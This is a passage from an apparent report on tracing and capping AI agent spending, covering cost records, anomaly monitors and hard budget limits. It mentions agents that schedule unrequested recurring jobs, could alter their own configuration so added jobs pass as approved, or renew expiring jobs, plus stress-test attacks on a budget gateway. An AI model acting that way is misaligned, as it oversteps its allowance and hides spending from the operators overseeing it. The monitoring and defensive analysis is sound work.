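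A gateway for model calls would log 58 requests and $1.72, a third of the true cost. If the report purchases also carry the run identifier, the operator sees the full $5.22. Adding the agent's name to each record shows that sub-agent B spent 81% of that total. The operator also needs the details of each purchase to discover that B bought the same report six times. AWS's *Agent cost visibility and attribution* lists separating coordination costs from worker costs as a goal, and in the table coordination accounts for 17 cents.

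### What a cost record must hold

OpenTelemetry, an open project that defines how programs record what they do, publishes the closest thing to a common format, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*. The format describes each operation as a span, which can sit inside a parent span. All the spans in one piece of work share a trace identifier.

| What to record | What the operator learns | OpenTelemetry field |
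|---|---|---|
| Run | Which calls belong together | Trace identifier |
| Parent | Which agent or step started this one | Parent span |
| Agent | Which agent made the call | Agent identifier and name |
| User | On whose behalf the agent worked | None required or recommended for agent calls |
| Model | Which price applies | Model requested and model that replied |
| Input, cached and output tokens | What the provider will charge | Separate counts, including cache reads and writes |
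| Tool charges | What the agent bought | The tool call, but no price |
| Trigger | Whether a person, a schedule or another agent started the run | None required or recommended |

Recording what triggered each run matters most for tracing unintended spending, because it shows whether a heartbeat or a question started the run. This record would also have helped the operator in *Agents of Chaos* who shut down Flux by mistake.

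OpenTelemetry also has a conversation identifier, but it can't replace the run identifier because a single OpenClaw session can contain hundreds of heartbeats and requests.

The OpenTelemetry format is unfinished, and field names may still change. Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026) explains that software should leave out a token count it can't readily obtain, so a missing number doesn't mean zero. In Claude Code, records of failed or aborted requests may have no token counts, according to Anthropic's *Observability with OpenTelemetry*, and these are often the requests an operator most wants to explain. Claude Code sends traces every 5 seconds and running totals every 60, so an operator who kills a runaway agent loses whatever it hasn't sent yet.

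The meaning of "input" varies between records. Claude Code's count excludes tokens that the provider reads from the cache or writes to it. In the example, sub-agent B processed 2.05 million input tokens, but Claude Code would report its "input" as zero and list the tokens under two other headings. Greptime shows a call with 2,841 input tokens, of which 1,523 apparently came from the cache. Adding the two kinds of count without converting them would give a meaningless total.

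Claude Code records more than the standard specifies, including an estimated dollar cost for each request and whether the main agent or a sub-agent made it, but an operator has to turn the records on first. By default, all user-defined sub-agents appear as "custom", and the user shown is the account that pays for the service. In the example, sub-agents A and B would have the same name, and the buyer would be missing unless the developer had added a field for the buyer.

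Snowflake, a data-storage company, offers a gateway between agents and models, now in public preview. For each request, the gateway records the user, the type of service and the credits spent in one row of a table, and it keeps the rows for a year. A request number links each row to a second table of the steps the agent took. Customers can let finance staff read these tables without letting them send requests. The gateway records nothing while logging is off, and it misses any agent that connects to a model by another route.

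Even a complete record of this kind gives the input as one number. *Total Cost of Agency*, a September 2026 paper, points out that common tracing tools don't separate the text an agent's memory adds from the rest of the prompt. It proposes counting the tokens in two passes with the provider's own counting tool, which is free and takes about 10 milliseconds. An OpenClaw operator could use such a count to see how much of the bill comes from MEMORY.md.

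### Whether a step was worth its cost

Knowing that sub-agent B spent $4.25 doesn't tell the operator how much of it was waste. Liu and Li sort the ways of finding out into three grades of evidence. The weakest is a proxy, such as a score for how much closer each step seemed to bring the agent to its goal. A better one is information dependency, which checks whether the final answer used anything that the step produced. The strongest is counterfactual replay, in which someone removes the step, runs everything after it again and compares the results:

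**contribution of a step = value of the original run − value of the run without that step**

If B's sixth report contributes nothing, replaying the run without it will normally produce an equally good comparison. But removing any one of the six copies would also change nothing, because the other five remain, so testing them one at a time would make even the first look useless. Testing them in combination avoids this error, but the number of combinations doubles with every step added.

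Replay also costs money, and it requires restoring everything to its earlier state. Liu and Li note that this is impossible when an agent has changed an outside system or when a website has hidden state. A single replay may also turn out better or worse by chance. For most operators, checking dependency is probably the practical choice, and it would be enough to show that B's last five reports added nothing to the answer.

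The record format that Liu and Li propose can hold these judgments but has no separate field for cached tokens. The omission is odd because they cite a study of coding agents in which cached text made up about 60% of the estimated cost.

### Expected against observed spending

Cost records also make it possible to separate designed use from emergent use. The operator works out what the settings should cost, subtracts that from what the agent used, and traces the remainder to particular runs. The idle OpenClaw agent from the earlier example should use 1.44 million input tokens a day. Suppose that its records show 5 million:

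**5.00 million − 1.44 million = 3.56 million tokens to explain**

On Opus 5.5 without caching, the remainder costs $14.24 a day. Sorting the records by trigger might give this result:

| Source | Calculation | Tokens per day | Kind of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeats, as expected | 48 × 30,000 | 1.44 million | Designed |
| Longer context in the heartbeats | 48 × 20,000 | 0.96 million | Depends on what lengthened it |
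| A job that the agent scheduled every 15 minutes | 96 × 20,000 | 1.92 million | Emergent |
| The owner's requests | From the records | 0.68 million | Mostly designed |

Only about half of the remainder is clearly emergent. The owner asked for some of it, and whether the longer heartbeats count depends on what lengthened them. The extra tokens are emergent if the agent wrote pages of unrequested notes into MEMORY.md, but if the owner's conversations lengthened the history, they result from OpenClaw's default of sending the full history. The scheduled job would be at least partly induced if a stranger had asked for it.

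Subtracting the expected token total from the actual total can hide spending. If OpenClaw skipped 20 heartbeats in a day because the agent was busy, heartbeats would use 600,000 fewer tokens than expected, and 600,000 tokens used by something else could go unnoticed. Comparing each schedule with its own records avoids this.

The figure for expected spending should come from a saved copy of the settings that the operator approved. An agent that can schedule jobs can change its own configuration, so if the operator calculates from the current list of jobs, any job the agent added will be counted as expected spending.

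This method works best for schedules. For a coding task, the operator can only compare a run with earlier runs of the same kind, but can still check the agent's code and settings for a limit on the number of calls. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that reads an agent's code and looks for loops that could keep calling a model or tool without any firm limit. The program raised 74 alerts in 6,549 public projects, and the researchers confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. One was in an assistant published by NVIDIA. If the model returned an empty reply, the code added a request for "a real output" and tried again, with no limit on attempts.

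The confirmed alerts give the program a precision of 92%, but this doesn't measure how many unlimited loops it missed. Hou and colleagues report that a general coding agent found only 50 of the 68 loops, but this comparison favours their program because it includes only loops that the program found. The program also can't detect an agent that stays within its limits while making no progress.

### Processes and scheduled jobs

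Some spending never appears in model records. Ash's monitoring scripts made no model calls, and neither did the DN42 agent's rented machines. An operator therefore also needs an inventory of everything agents have left running, covering the processes on each computer, the scheduled jobs in the agent program and the operating system, and the machines and storage in each cloud account.

Each entry should list the run that started it, its purpose, its hourly cost and its planned end date. An entry whose run has finished is a candidate for deletion, but it isn't always waste, because a user may have asked for a website that stays online or a report every Monday.

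A leftover process is hard to link to its run once it has separated from the agent. When tracing is on, Claude Code passes the trace identifier to the commands it runs. Anthropic intends this for programs that produce their own traces, but on Linux an operator could probably also read the identifier from a leftover process's environment. For cloud machines, an agent's standing instructions or templates can require a tag with the run identifier. Such tags would at least have made the DN42 agent's duplicate machines easy to find and delete together.

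### Detecting unusual runs

Comparing schedules and runs by hand takes time, so companies also use anomaly detection, which raises an alert when a measurement moves far from its usual range. AWS's *Agent cost governance and continuous optimization* warns that a runaway agent can go unnoticed among the other activity that ordinary computer metrics record. It recommends watching agent-specific measurements, such as tokens per session and the rate of tool calls.

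The number of calls per run is probably the best simple signal, because it explained most of the variation in cost in Kumar's reconstruction. Repeated identical calls point more directly to a loop, but this test misses loops in which the agent varies its requests. It also flags agents that repeat a call for good reason, such as to check every minute whether a build has finished. Fast context growth may mean that an agent keeps reopening a file, or only that someone asked it to read a long contract.

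AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP02 Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns* suggests collecting two to four weeks of normal data, then sending a warning at two standard deviations from normal and a critical alert at three. It also suggests alerts for sessions that use five times the average number of tokens, tool calls at three times the usual rate, and workflows that cost twice their historical average.

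These thresholds are recommendations, not test results. If a signal follows a normal distribution and the system checks it every five minutes, it will exceed two standard deviations by chance 6 or 7 times a day, and three standard deviations about once every two and a half days. Costs have more extreme values than a normal distribution, so this would probably happen more often.

A token alert on the whole run can also miss excess use by one sub-agent. If sub-agent B had behaved like A, the supplier comparison would have used about 544,000 tokens and cost $1.77. The actual run used 4.4 times as many tokens, just under the fivefold alert threshold. B used 9 times as many tokens as A, which would have set off the alert if the operator had measured each sub-agent separately. The run's total cost was 2.9 times normal, so the cost alert would also have gone off.

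The cost alert works much better with a separate baseline for each kind of task. Given the spread Smékal measured in reruns of one task, only about 6 runs in 1,000 would cost more than twice the average by chance. A single baseline for all five of Smékal's tasks could miss a cheap task that cost several times its usual amount, and might trigger an alert every time the most expensive task ran.

The baseline also includes any waste that was there from the start. An agent that has sent needless heartbeats since its first day therefore looks normal, and only a calculation from its settings will reveal the waste.

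The best accuracy measurements are for detecting failures, not costs. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tested monitors that learn from healthy runs and look for changes in an agent's output and tool use. Across nine sets of runs, the main monitor caught between 48% and 100% of loops. In a comparison covering every kind of failure tested, a monitor caught 54% of failed runs and raised false alarms on 17% of healthy ones.

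A false-alarm rate of 17% is too high for a rare problem. If 10 runs in 1,000 fail, such a monitor would catch about 5 of them and raise about 168 false alarms, so roughly 1 alert in 32 would be real. An operator will soon stop reading alerts like these.

Changing the model can make the baseline useless. Dubey trained the monitor on one small open model and then used it on another doing the same tasks. The monitor did no better than chance and raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs, but it worked well again after retraining on the new model. A company that moves its agents to a newer model should therefore expect to collect a new baseline, and this kind of alert will give it little protection until it does.

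When Dubey tested the monitor on runs from another project, it caught about half of the failures that continued for at least nine steps and none that ended within three. The most expensive loops tend to be long, so a monitor may be better at catching costly failures than its overall score suggests. But this is an inference, because the tests didn't measure spending, and most of them used models far smaller than those in commercial agents.

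Microsoft tested TokenOps in 27 trials but hasn't yet measured how accurately it identifies runs that should be halted. Operators can estimate a detector's false alarm rate by running it for a few weeks without acting on its alerts and counting how many come from healthy runs. To estimate how many runaways it misses, they would have to stage some, as Muku did with escaped processes, because real ones are too rare.

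## Limits that stop an agent before it spends

An anomaly alert arrives after an agent has spent some money, and it doesn't stop the spending unless somebody responds. A hard limit stops further spending automatically. Some hard limits check the budget before each call, and others check it only afterwards.

Suppose that a run has a budget of 500,000 tokens and has used 430,000. The agent's next call has 60,000 tokens of input, and the request lets the model write at most 16,000 tokens. A check made beforehand adds the most that the call could use:

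**430,000 + 60,000 + 16,000 = 506,000**

The call could bring the run's total to 506,000, which is over the budget, so the program must refuse it. If the program checked only after each call, it would allow this one, because the 430,000 already used is under the limit.

Checking beforehand can also block a call that would have stayed within budget, because the program can count the input but has to assume the longest possible output. If the model had written only 5,000 tokens, the run would have ended at 495,000, within its budget. The operator could lower the maximum output to 10,000 tokens so that the call fits, but then the model might stop in the middle of its answer.

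The late check does little harm here, since the overshoot is 1.2% of the budget. But with a late check, an agent can overshoot by nearly a whole call, and a single call to a model with a million-token context can be larger than this budget.

### Agent Contracts

In *Agent Contracts*, Ye and Tan (2026) propose setting an agent's limits in a formal contract before it starts. They cite a news report about two research agents that asked each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. At about $178 an hour, the spending was slow enough that almost any limit would have prevented most of it.

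A contract has seven parts:

**C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ)**

I describes the input, and O describes the required output. S lists the tools and skills the agent may use, R gives its resource limits, and T gives its time limit. Φ contains the success criteria, and Ψ contains the conditions that end the contract whether or not the agent has succeeded.

R can limit several resources at once, for example 100,000 tokens, 10 web searches and $5. If cᵢ(t) is the amount of resource i that the agent has used by time t, and bᵢ is its budget, the rule is:

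**cᵢ(t) ≤ bᵢ for every resource i**

Running out of any one resource ends the contract, even if the agent has plenty of the others. (The formal rules count an agent that uses exactly its budget as both within the limit and in violation, which a real program would have to settle.)

An agent can issue contracts to sub-agents, but it can't create new budget by doing so. For each resource, everything that the n agents use must fit within the original budget B:

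**c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ ≤ B**

Ye and Tan suggest reserving 10% to 15% of a token budget and dividing the rest among sub-agents according to the expected difficulty of their tasks. With 100,000 tokens and a 10% reserve, three sub-agents whose tasks have expected difficulties in the ratio 3:2:1 would get 45,000, 30,000 and 15,000. If the first finishes after using 25,000, its unused 20,000 go into the reserve, which then holds 30,000 tokens for the other two to draw on.

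In the largest of four experiments, one agent wrote code for 70 programming problems, and another tested the code and asked for revisions. With a contract, the pair could use up to 50,000 tokens, three rounds and six model calls per problem, and received notices of how much they had used. Without one, they had up to six rounds, no token limit and no notices. The contract reduced average token use by 90%, from 34,606 to 3,461.

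The token limit probably contributed little to the saving. The average run with a contract used only 7% of its 50,000 tokens, and usage varied so little between runs that few, if any, can have come close to the limit. The saving must have come mostly from the caps on rounds and calls, the notices, or both. The experiment can't separate their effects because Ye and Tan changed the caps and notices together.

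The agents with contracts also solved fewer problems, 37 instead of 42. The difference isn't statistically significant, but an experiment with 70 problems could easily miss a real loss of that size.

Another experiment divided a budget of 100,000 tokens among three agents that researched a topic, analysed the findings and wrote a report. Ye and Tan report no violations of the conservation rule in 50 trials. This is unsurprising, because the program applied the rule when it assigned the budgets, which only required adding three numbers. One agent still used 56,000 tokens against a budget of 40,000 before the program stopped it.

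That overrun happens because the program can count a call's tokens only after the call ends, so it can block the next call but can't stop the current one from exceeding the limit. Ye and Tan acknowledge this and argue that contracts are most useful against long sequences of calls, such as retry loops. In a small test with 24 writing tasks, one agent without a contract got stuck evaluating its own drafts and never submitted anything, while the agent with a contract finished the same task.

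### Bounded Autonomy

In *Bounded Autonomy*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) price each call before sending it. A control program called the Host divides the task into a fixed set of subtasks and keeps an account for each. Every call to a model or tool passes through the Host's gateway, which the agent can't bypass because it has no keys of its own.

The gateway first works out a quote for the call:

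**quote = input tokens + safety margin + maximum output tokens**

The gateway reserves that amount from the subtask's account and sends the request. When the reply arrives, the gateway deducts the tokens actually used and returns the rest to the account. If the connection breaks and the gateway can't tell whether the model replied, it keeps the tokens reserved and doesn't resend the request until it finds out.

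Every token in the total budget H is therefore always in one of five places:

**H = spent + reserved + subtask accounts + unallocated + recovery pool**

The Host funds each subtask only once, and the agent gets nothing more by retrying, restarting or renaming it. An agent stuck on one subtask therefore can't use up the budget for later ones.

Chen and colleagues set the size of the account from records of normal runs. For each type of task, they took the most demanding subtask in each recorded task, found the 95th percentile of those, adjusted the figure with a check on tasks they had left out, and added 2%. They based the figure on quotes as well as actual use. In the earlier example, a run that ends at 495,000 tokens still needs a budget of 506,000, because otherwise the gateway would refuse its last call.

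Tests of the system covered 127 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight or fixing a phone connection, and used two models, Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The comparison agent had the same list of subtasks but no accounts or gateway.

On normal tasks, the limits did not lower the overall success rate and barely changed token use. With Qwen, the success rate was 76% with and without the limits, and token use rose 0.2%. With DeepSeek, the success rate rose from 83% to 86%, and token use fell 1.4%. Results varied more within single domains. With Qwen, success on retail tasks dropped from 69% to 64%, and telecom tasks used 9.1% more tokens. But there were only 39 retail tasks, so the drop amounts to two tasks. Chen and colleagues measured the overhead in tokens, not time, and did not count the tokens used in the runs that set the budgets.

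They then attacked both agents in three ways. The table gives the results with Qwen at the highest strength of each attack.

| Attack | Tokens without limits | Tokens with limits | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junk text added to the context up to four times | 274,700 | 212,800 | −14 points |
| One tool result with 512 KiB of repeated text | 912,800 | about 211,000 | −3 points |
| Up to four false timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | +5 points |

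The limits worked best against the oversized tool result, where they cut token use by 77% with little lost work. They cut it by only 23% against the repeated junk text, and the agent completed 43% of its tasks instead of 57%. The false errors are a weak test of protection against loops like the accounting agent's 15,000 retries. Each task had at most four errors, and even the agent without limits used only about a fifth more tokens than normal, so there was little waste to prevent.

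The method also needs tasks whose steps are known in advance and whose results a program can check, since the Host confirms each finished subtask in the underlying database. Correcting a ledger entry might qualify, but an open-ended research question wouldn't. Most bug fixes wouldn't either, because the developer doesn't know at the start which parts of the code need work.

### Sub-agents that share a balance

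Reservations matter even more when several agents spend from the same budget at once. Suppose the run with 70,000 tokens left has three sub-agents, each about to make a call with a quote of 30,000. If all three read the balance before any of them spends, each finds enough for its own call. All three calls go ahead, and the run can reach 520,000 tokens.

The agents in this example share one count, unlike the two processes in Microsoft's TokenOps test, and they still overspend. The fault is the gap between reading the balance and reducing it. The program has to do both in one indivisible step, which programmers call an atomic operation:

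| Step | Balance after it |
|---|---|
| Start | 70,000 |
| Sub-agent A reserves 30,000 | 40,000 |
| Sub-agent B reserves 30,000 | 10,000 |
| Sub-agent C asks for 30,000 and must wait | 10,000 |
| A uses 20,000 and returns 10,000 | 20,000 |
| B uses 18,000 and returns 12,000 | 32,000 |
| C reserves 30,000 | 2,000 |

All three calls run, and their total can't exceed 498,000. C only has to wait for A and B to finish. If their replies had been longer, C would have been refused.

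The possible overshoot grows with the number of agents. If 50 sub-agents, as in early versions of Anthropic's research system, each made a 30,000-token call at the same time, the same run could reach 1.93 million tokens.

An operator can avoid this race by giving each sub-agent its own share of the tokens in advance, as Ye and Tan do. But then one agent may run out while another still has tokens it will never need, and those return to the pool only when the second agent finishes.

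### Amazon Bedrock Gateway

Agent Contracts and Bounded Autonomy are research systems that count tokens within one run. In December 2026, AWS announced a commercial limit in dollars through Amazon Bedrock Gateway, which sits in front of its Bedrock service. The gateway is in gated preview, so only selected customers can use it.

KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) reports that a company can set a dollar limit for each user, group or IAM role (a set of AWS permissions that a person or program can use). When spending reaches the limit, requests stop before they reach a model. Each response includes the remaining budget, and AWS's CloudTrail log records every change to a limit, so staff can't raise one unnoticed the way the developer using Cursor did. CIOL's *AWS Targets Faster Application Launches and Lower AI Costs for Scaling Businesses* (2026) reports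 that the gateway recognises users through AWS's own system or common sign-in services such as Okta.

According to Goldstuck, Garman said in a speech that the gateway enforces the budget "before a request ever gets to the model". This could mean that the gateway reserves budget in advance, as in Bounded Autonomy, or only that it refuses new requests once past spending has reached the limit. KBY Technologies' description fits the second meaning better. If that reading is right, the last call can still push spending over the budget.

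In an example from the documentation for agentgateway, an open-source gateway, a key has a limit of $0.008 and each request costs about $0.003. Two requests bring spending to $0.006, which is still under the limit, so the gateway accepts a third, bringing the total to $0.009. An overshoot of a tenth of a cent doesn't matter, but it could be much larger if 50 agents using the same key each sent a long request while spending was still under the limit.

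Even so, the new gateway is a clear improvement for AWS customers. Bedrock previously had no built-in cap per user, according to *How to Enforce Per-User Spending Limits on Amazon Bedrock*, a guide on AWS's question-and-answer site, re:Post. The guide describes a workaround that withdraws a user's access when they exceed their budget. It relies either on billing records, which lag by about an hour, or on logs of model calls, which are faster but cost more to process. The software company Jamf built a system of this kind that checks each engineer's spending every 15 minutes, according to HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Tokenomics at scale*. An agent spending as fast as the accounting agent would spend $12,500 between checks.

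AWS says companies can "stay confident spend won't exceed what they planned", ITPro's *AWS eyes AI cost savings with new cost controls* (2026) reports. This depends on how they configure the gateway, because a budget can be set to only send an alert. Like other gateways for model calls, the gateway doesn't limit purchases such as the DN42 agent's machines.

A per-user budget also doesn't limit what a single run can spend. If someone has $1,000 a month and starts an agent on the first day, the agent can spend all of it overnight, and the person then can't use any model until the limit resets or an administrator raises it. Giving each agent its own IAM role, as KBY Technologies recommends, at least keeps one agent from using up another's budget.

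### What other limits miss

Most agent programs have simpler limits. Ye and Tan compared eight widely used frameworks and found that all of them offered limits on steps and time, but none offered a limit on money spent.

A step limit is easy to understand, but steps can differ greatly in size. By the formula for a growing context, 100 calls use 6.95 million input tokens if the first has 20,000 tokens and each later call adds 1,000. If each later call adds 10,000 instead, they use 51.5 million.

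A time limit protects against a process that hangs, but an agent can spend a great deal in a short time. A limit can also reduce the number of correct answers. Ye and Tan gave a model 50 logic puzzles under different limits. With 8 seconds and no extended reasoning, it solved 70% and ran out of time on 26%. With 30 seconds and moderate reasoning, it solved 86% and ran out of time on 10%. If the unsolved puzzles include the timeouts, the model gave only two wrong answers in each setting, and the whole difference came from unfinished puzzles. In a third setting, with a 10-second limit, the average attempt took 12.5 seconds, which suggests that the limit didn't interrupt calls already in progress.

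A loop breaker that only counts identical calls misses an agent that varies its requests. The gateway in Bounded Autonomy also checks whether the database has changed, which would catch an agent that keeps rewording its request without correcting the record. However, this check could also stop an agent that is only waiting for a slow job to finish.

AWS re:Post's *Real time spend governance for Amazon Bedrock with an autonomous spend agent* gives an example in which a monitor flags a looping search agent that makes 22 tool calls per request instead of its normal 3. A second agent investigates and proposes a restriction. The second agent also runs in a loop of model calls, so it needs its own limit.

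The accounting agent spent about $3.33 per call and $833 per minute. The table shows estimates of how much the agent would have spent before each kind of limit stopped it.

| Limit | Spending before the limit takes effect |
|---|---|
| Loop breaker after five failed attempts | $17 |
| Maximum of 100 calls | $333 |
| Budget of $1,500 | $1,500, after less than two minutes |
| Spending check every 15 minutes | Up to $12,500 |
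| Time limit of 35 minutes, as in Bounded Autonomy | About $29,000 |

These figures assume that the calls ran one after another. If about 125 were in progress at a time, as the agent's speed suggests, a limit that doesn't reserve money for unfinished calls could allow roughly another $400 of spending.

An expiry date limits a job that keeps running after the agent has finished, which none of the limits above does. If Flux's polling job cost $17.28 a day, as in the earlier estimate, an automatic expiry after one day would have capped the total at that amount. The scheduling program has to enforce the date, because an agent that can create jobs can probably also renew them. Expiry doesn't limit what a job spends before that date, and deleting a scheduled job may not stop programs it has already started.

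The operator can limit cloud spending by restricting the agent's key, though limiting the size and number of machines doesn't cap data transfer. AWS also announced a service that gives each agent its own identity, with no more access than the person it works for. This would have done little for the DN42 operator, who had full access to the account and could have passed all of it to the agent.

Some companies limit each employee's monthly spending. Uber capped users' spending after it used up its annual AI budget in four months, according to ITPro. Such a cap makes the company's total predictable, but it applies to people, not tasks. If each employee may spend $1,500 a month on each tool, someone with three tools can spend $4,500, and a single runaway agent can use up one tool's whole allowance. A careful employee with an unusually large project could reach the same cap without wasting anything.

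### When a limit stops useful work

The main objection to hard limits is that they stop agents that would have succeeded, after the operator has paid for most of the work. The clearest evidence comes from Bounded Autonomy, in which Chen and colleagues normally let an interrupted agent resume from a small reserve. Without the reserve, Qwen completed 21% to 31% of its tasks under the three attacks, compared with 55% to 64% with it.

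Given the spread that Smékal measured between runs of the same task, a limit set at the average cost would stop about 44% of ordinary runs, while a limit at twice the average would stop hardly any. An operator who repeats one kind of task can therefore set a limit that prevents a large loss and rarely interrupts an ordinary run, but for a new kind of task there are no records from which to calculate that limit.

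Money already spent is a poor reason to continue. Suppose an agent has spent $15 on a fix worth $20 and needs another $5 to finish. Spending the $5 makes sense if the chance of success is above 25%, however much the agent has already spent. But a hard limit can destroy the value of the partial work, because starting again would cost much more than $5.

Saving that work answers much of the objection. Bounded Autonomy sets aside 10% of the total budget for recovery and allows three attempts per run. The Host rebuilds a short context from results it has confirmed, leaves out the junk text, and lets the agent continue the interrupted subtask. The agents used less than 40% of this reserve under each attack, but setting it aside leaves only 90% of the budget for ordinary work. The agents completed 81% of interrupted subtasks after an oversized tool result, but only 59% after repeated errors.

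Staged warnings give people time to decide before the limit takes effect. In an example from Databricks, a data and AI company, emails go out when monthly spending reaches $40,000 and $45,000, and a block takes effect at $50,000. The DN42 agent, if its reported bill is right, would have taken about 37 hours to get from the first email to the block, while the accounting agent would have taken 12 minutes. AWS re:Post's *Governing Amazon Bedrock costs* recommends alerts at 50%, 80% and 100% of a budget.

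A program can also slow an agent down instead of stopping it. Claude Code AWS Gateway's *Budgets*, from a community project, describes three responses to an exhausted budget: notify someone, slow the requests, or block them. Slowing the requests lets the agent keep working while somebody looks at it, but an agent stuck in a loop will keep spending money, only more slowly.

The remaining option is to pause the agent and ask a person for more budget. Jamf's system has a table of exceptions that raise one engineer's limit for a fixed period, so a temporary increase can't become permanent by accident. Approval works badly at night, when an agent may wait eight hours for an answer, and when people approve every request out of habit, as Jenkins did with his agent's suggestions. A request would be easier to judge if it included the work finished, the amount spent and the extra budget requested,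 though agents tend to underestimate their own token use.

### Telling an agent how much is left

An agent that knows its remaining budget might plan better and never reach the limit. The coding experiment by Ye and Tan is encouraging because its agents used far less than they were allowed. But those agents also had fewer rounds, so it is unclear how much of the reduction came from the budget notices.

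Earlier research separates the two a little better. Ye and Tan describe a 2025 study of tool-using agents, which found that a larger allowance of tool calls did not by itself improve results. Agents used a larger allowance well only when the researchers also made them aware of the budget, with a method called BATS. The benefit was better use of the allowance rather than lower spending.

Another method, TALE, tells a model its token budget for a single reasoning problem. It cut token use by 68% and reduced accuracy by less than 5%, but the models often exceeded a budget that was too tight. Telling a model its budget is therefore useful alongside a hard limit but is a poor replacement for one.

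The position of the notice in the context also affects its cost. Ye and Tan suggest putting the remaining budget in the system prompt, which comes at the beginning. If the number changes before every call, the cache misses each time, which would raise the cost of the first worked example from $1.59 to about $15. Putting the notice at the end of the context avoids nearly all of that increase.

Bedrock Gateway returns the remaining budget with each response, and a developer could pass that figure on to the model. But the budget applies to a user, group or role, so an agent with $900 left for the month couldn't infer from that figure whether its current task should cost $1 or $100. The operator would have to set a separate budget for the task.
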